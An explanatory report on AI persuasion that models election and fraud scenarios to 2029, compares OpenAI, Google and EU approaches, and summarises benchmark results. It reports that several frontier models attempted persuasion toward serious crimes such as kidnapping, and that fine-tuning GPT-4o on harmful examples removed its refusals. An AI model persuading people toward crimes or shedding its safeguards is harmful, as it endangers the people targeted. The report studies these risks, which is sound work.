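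Politicians may also benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a politician's real scandal and then about the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but it was largely ineffective against video. It did not reduce general trust in the media.

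The finding about written reports doesn't depend on deepfakes, since politicians could call an article fake long before AI could write one. The finding about video is more relevant to AI but may be out of date, because the experiments predate today's video generators. In a more recent test, viewers judged 21% of real videos to be fake. But they knew some of the clips were deepfakes, and people are probably less suspicious when they watch the news.

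Distrust can also hurt the people who use AI. Talarico's "Made by humans" line depends on voters disliking AI ads, and campaigns may run fewer of these ads if they lose votes over them. But the same distrust is harmful when it makes voters doubt a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe.

To find out whether this is happening, researchers could show a new sample of people a mixture of real and fake political clips every year. They would need to repeat some clips each year so that better fakes didn't distort the comparison. If people were becoming more distrustful in general, they would call fewer of the repeated clips real, including the genuine ones. If they were just getting better at spotting fakes, they would reject more of the fake clips but still believe the real ones.

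## What would different rates of growth mean?

If AI stopped becoming more persuasive tomorrow, fraud would probably keep growing, because cheaper conversations would let criminals pursue people who aren't worth their time today. Elections would be better protected, unless many more voters began having political conversations with chatbots.

The three scenarios below run from 2026 to 2029. They can show which changes would matter most, but they are not predictions. Some of their numbers come from experiments on other questions, and others are invented.

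### Three paths to 2029

All three paths start from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In those experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and about 14% of that effect remained months later.

On the plateau path, both figures stay the same while computing gets 4.7 times cheaper every year, the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for abilities AI has had for two years. At that rate, $1 of computing would cost about 1 cent after three years (4.7³ ≈ 104).

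On the steady path, cost falls by the same amount, but the persuasive effect rises by 2 points a year, to 20 points. Larger models alone might add about one point a year, so this assumes better post-training and instructions add another.

On the jump path, developers train chatbots on real purchases, donations or payments, and the chatbots keep up relationships for months without human help. The effect doubles to 28 points, and 40% of it remains when people vote because the chatbot keeps returning to the subject. No experiment has come close to this. A long relationship also uses ten times as much computing as one conversation.

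For elections, suppose that on every path 5% of voters talk with a chatbot that argues for one side. The average shift in opinion is then exposure × effect × persistence.

Suppose a fraud gang is deciding whether to pursue sceptical people, of whom one in 10,000 would pay $2,000. Pursuing them is profitable if the chance of success times the victim's loss is more than the cost of a conversation. In 2026 each conversation costs $1 in computing, plus 10 cents for things that don't get cheaper, such as phone numbers and bank accounts. The chance of success rises in proportion to the persuasive effect. On the jump path, each victim also loses twice as much, because a longer relationship lets the gang ask for money more than once.

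| Path | Average shift in opinion (points) | Gang's profit per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Today (2026) | 0.05 × 14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.10 | 1/10,000 × $2,000 − $1.10 = −$0.90 |
| Plateau (2029) | 0.05 × 14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.10 | 1/10,000 × $2,000 − $0.11 = $0.09 |
| Steady (2029) | 0.05 × 20 × 0.14 = 0.14 | 1.43/10,000 × $2,000 − $0.11 ≈ $0.18 |
| Jump (2029) | 0.05 × 28 × 0.40 = 0.56 | 2/10,000 × $4,000 − $0.20 = $0.60 |

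A profit of 9 cents per conversation can add up, because an AI can hold a great many conversations. A million of them would produce 100 victims, who would lose $200,000 in total, and the gang would keep $90,000 after costs.

The opinion figures suit a referendum on an unfamiliar policy better than a choice between candidates. In the experiment on the 2024 American election, chatbots moved opponents by at most 3.9 points. Using that value would cut the plateau figure to about 0.03. The table also covers only the case in which one side uses chatbots. If both did, much of the effect would cancel out.

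The weakest assumption about fraud is that a chatbot that changes opinions more will also get more people to pay. The petition experiments found no correlation between changing opinions and getting people to act, so the gang's success could rise much faster than the chatbot's effect on opinions, or not at all.

### Would a plateau protect elections more than bank accounts?

It is plausible that fraud depends mainly on cost and reach, while elections depend mainly on exposure. If so, a plateau in ability would do little to stop fraud from growing. The table supports this for sceptical targets, because cheaper computing makes them worth pursuing even if AI becomes no more persuasive. Without cheaper computing, the gang would lose 81 cents per conversation on the steady path and $9.30 on the jump path, where long relationships use so much computing.

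But cost matters much less for people who are easier to fool. If one person in 100 would pay, the gang already makes $18.90 per conversation in 2026. Making computing 100 times cheaper adds 99 cents to that, while raising the persuasive effect from 14 to 20 points adds $8.57. A gang that already uses AI on its most promising targets would therefore gain more from a more persuasive AI than from a cheaper one. Lower costs matter mainly because they make more people profitable to target, and nobody knows how many people are too sceptical to be profitable now but would still occasionally pay.

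The result for sceptical targets is also sensitive to the gang's other costs. If phone numbers and accounts cost 25 cents per conversation instead of 10, the gang would lose 6 cents per conversation on the plateau path and make only 3 cents on the steady path. Making phone numbers slightly harder to get in bulk could cancel out three years of cheaper computing.

Cheaper computing does much less for political persuasion, since most of the cost of a political conversation is in finding someone willing to have it. Exposure matters more. Raising it from 5% to just over 7% would have the same effect as three years of steady growth in ability:

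0.14 ÷ (14 × 0.14) ≈ 0.07

On the plateau path, exposure of about 29% would have as large an effect as the jump. That is plausible, since about 8% of American adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms. But asking a chatbot for an election date is very different from having a long conversation with one that argues for only one side.

Timing could matter as much. If the 5% had their conversations the day before the vote, almost none of the effect would have faded, and the average shift on the plateau path would be 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points, more than on the jump path with conversations months earlier. So even if chatbots stopped getting more persuasive, a campaign could still have a larger effect by reaching more people or reaching them closer to the vote.

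### Three approaches to the risk

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk there only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, investigating misuse, and setting rules for its models' behaviour. Those rules, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), forbid using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

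OpenAI did not say in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed. Persuasion is clearly measurable, since experiments can now estimate its effects to within a point or two. The last criterion is the most likely, because one conversation changes opinions only a little and most of the change fades. But a stolen election or an emptied savings account can be very hard to put right.

The removal had critics. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society must respond to many aspects of persuasion but thinks this doesn't let OpenAI "off the hook". The old framework's highest level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. No experiment has shown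 anything like that, so keeping the category would not have blocked any model at that level so far, but it would have committed OpenAI to checking whether its models had reached it.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives the reasons as a new model's hacking ability and a break-in by an unreleased model. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the framework in use.

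Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework and told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe harm is likely. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches it. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other misuse and that society can defend itself, so the benefits of very strict security would not justify slowing innovation. Even so, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes an assessment against the threshold.

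The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it and assess it again until it is acceptable. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but it gives companies a way to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

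OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its own framework but includes manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators. That document divides hacking, weapons and loss of control into three tiers of severity, but has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

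The scenarios give OpenAI's argument some support. A test before release can measure how persuasive a model is, but not how many voters a campaign will reach with it, and exposure matters more on all three paths. Monitoring can detect a campaign that reaches many people. But a company can monitor only its own service, and by the time it detects a new ability, people are already using it. Testing before release would be particularly valuable on the jump path, where the ability changes quickly.

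None of these approaches fits cheap fraud well. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other attempts to sway public opinion. One of its benchmarks for severe harm is $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while a million conversations on the plateau path would cost victims $200,000. Google's threshold takes economic harm into account, so it could cover large-scale fraud. But the threshold depends on what a model can do, and on the plateau path fraud grows without any change in models' abilities.

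### Which models refuse to persuade

Companies can also train a model to refuse. The safety research organisation FAR.AI measures this with its Attempt-to-Persuade test, described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tell one model to persuade someone of a statement. A second model plays that person, and a third judges whether the first model's replies attempt persuasion. The 600 statements range from the claim that cake is better than pie to encouragement to kidnap people for ransom.

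In August 2025 many leading models tried to persuade people even of statements that encouraged serious crimes. When Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested newer models six months later, the results differed widely between companies (*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, 2026). The table gives the share of cases in which each model attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics.

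| Model | Results published | Attempted persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | August 2025 | About 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Near zero |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | February 2026 | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | February 2026 | About 25% |

The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a request before answering, made a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro and none for the other two new models. The instructions told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without that line or the statement that this was a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion in 75% of cases.

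Google had made progress before this. After the researchers reported the problem in 2025, a new version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing than earlier versions. Rates then rose and fell from one release to the next, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro. Near-zero rates are achievable, but a company has to check every release. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these results don't describe its newest models.

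Google also found in its own tests that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than earlier models to try to manipulate people, but it saw no evidence that the model was more effective at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of one kind of belief change had more than doubled compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the margins of error were so wide that the increase was not statistically significant. They think the model probably was more effective, but the data are too weak to confirm it. This is a problem for any safety threshold, because a company that runs a small test could miss a large increase.

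The near-zero rates are also weak evidence about elections or fraud. When asked to promote conspiracy theories or encourage people to bypass safety rules, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time. Most political persuasion is legitimate, and a model that refused to argue for a tax policy could not help students and campaign staff who need such arguments. The early messages in a romance scam are friendly, so a model may also have no reason to refuse to write them.

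### Refusals and open-weight models

Even if a model refused every harmful request, that would protect people only from users who have to go through the company. To see how easily someone could remove the refusals, Kowal and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on harmful examples. It had refused 10% to 40% of requests on the most harmful topics, depending on the topic, but almost never refused after the training.

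OpenAI could at least cancel a customer's access to GPT-4o, but nobody can cut off someone who retrains an open-weight model on their own computer. Google warns in its framework that releasing a model's parameters may also let people remove its safeguards.

On the plateau path, open-weight models would have time to catch up with the best closed ones, perhaps within about a year. A closed model's refusals would then only inconvenience a determined criminal. On the jump path, the most persuasive systems would depend on records of which conversations led people to pay or donate. A company with millions of customers would have far more of these records than most criminals, so it could keep its lead longer, unless someone stole the data or the model.

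### Signs to watch for

By 2029, several measurements should look different on the three paths.

| Measurement | Plateau | Steady | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect when researchers repeat the 2026 opinion experiments | About 14 points | About 20 points | Well above 20 points |
| Share of the effect left at a vote months later | About 14% | About 14% | About 40%, with regular contact |
| Chatbots trained on real donations, compared with ones that only have instructions | Little better | Somewhat better | Far better |
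| Who asks for the money in a long scam | Mostly people | Mostly people | Mostly AI |
| Fraud victims | More of them, with similar losses each | More of them, with similar losses each | More of them, with larger losses each |

The opinion experiments are the clearest way to tell the plateau from steady growth, but they could miss a jump. A company that trained a sales chatbot on its customers' purchases might never publish the results, so the first public sign could be an unexplained rise in sales. Researchers could look for a jump sooner by paying people to shop with commercial chatbots and comparing what they buy with what they choose from an ordinary search page.

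Fraud statistics are harder to interpret. The FTC reports a rise in very large losses, which suggests long scams more than a flood of low-effort ones, but criminals may just be choosing richer targets. Interviews with people who leave scam compounds would be more informative. If those people began to report that AI was making the final request for money, or that the compounds needed far fewer workers, the jump path would look much more likely.

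Two other measurements would show how much harm to expect on any path. One is the share of voters who discuss candidates or policies with a chatbot, which surveys could track at every election. The other is the full cost of a scam conversation, including the phone number and the bank account. If that cost stopped falling, scammers would still find it unprofitable to pursue sceptical people, even as computing became cheaper.
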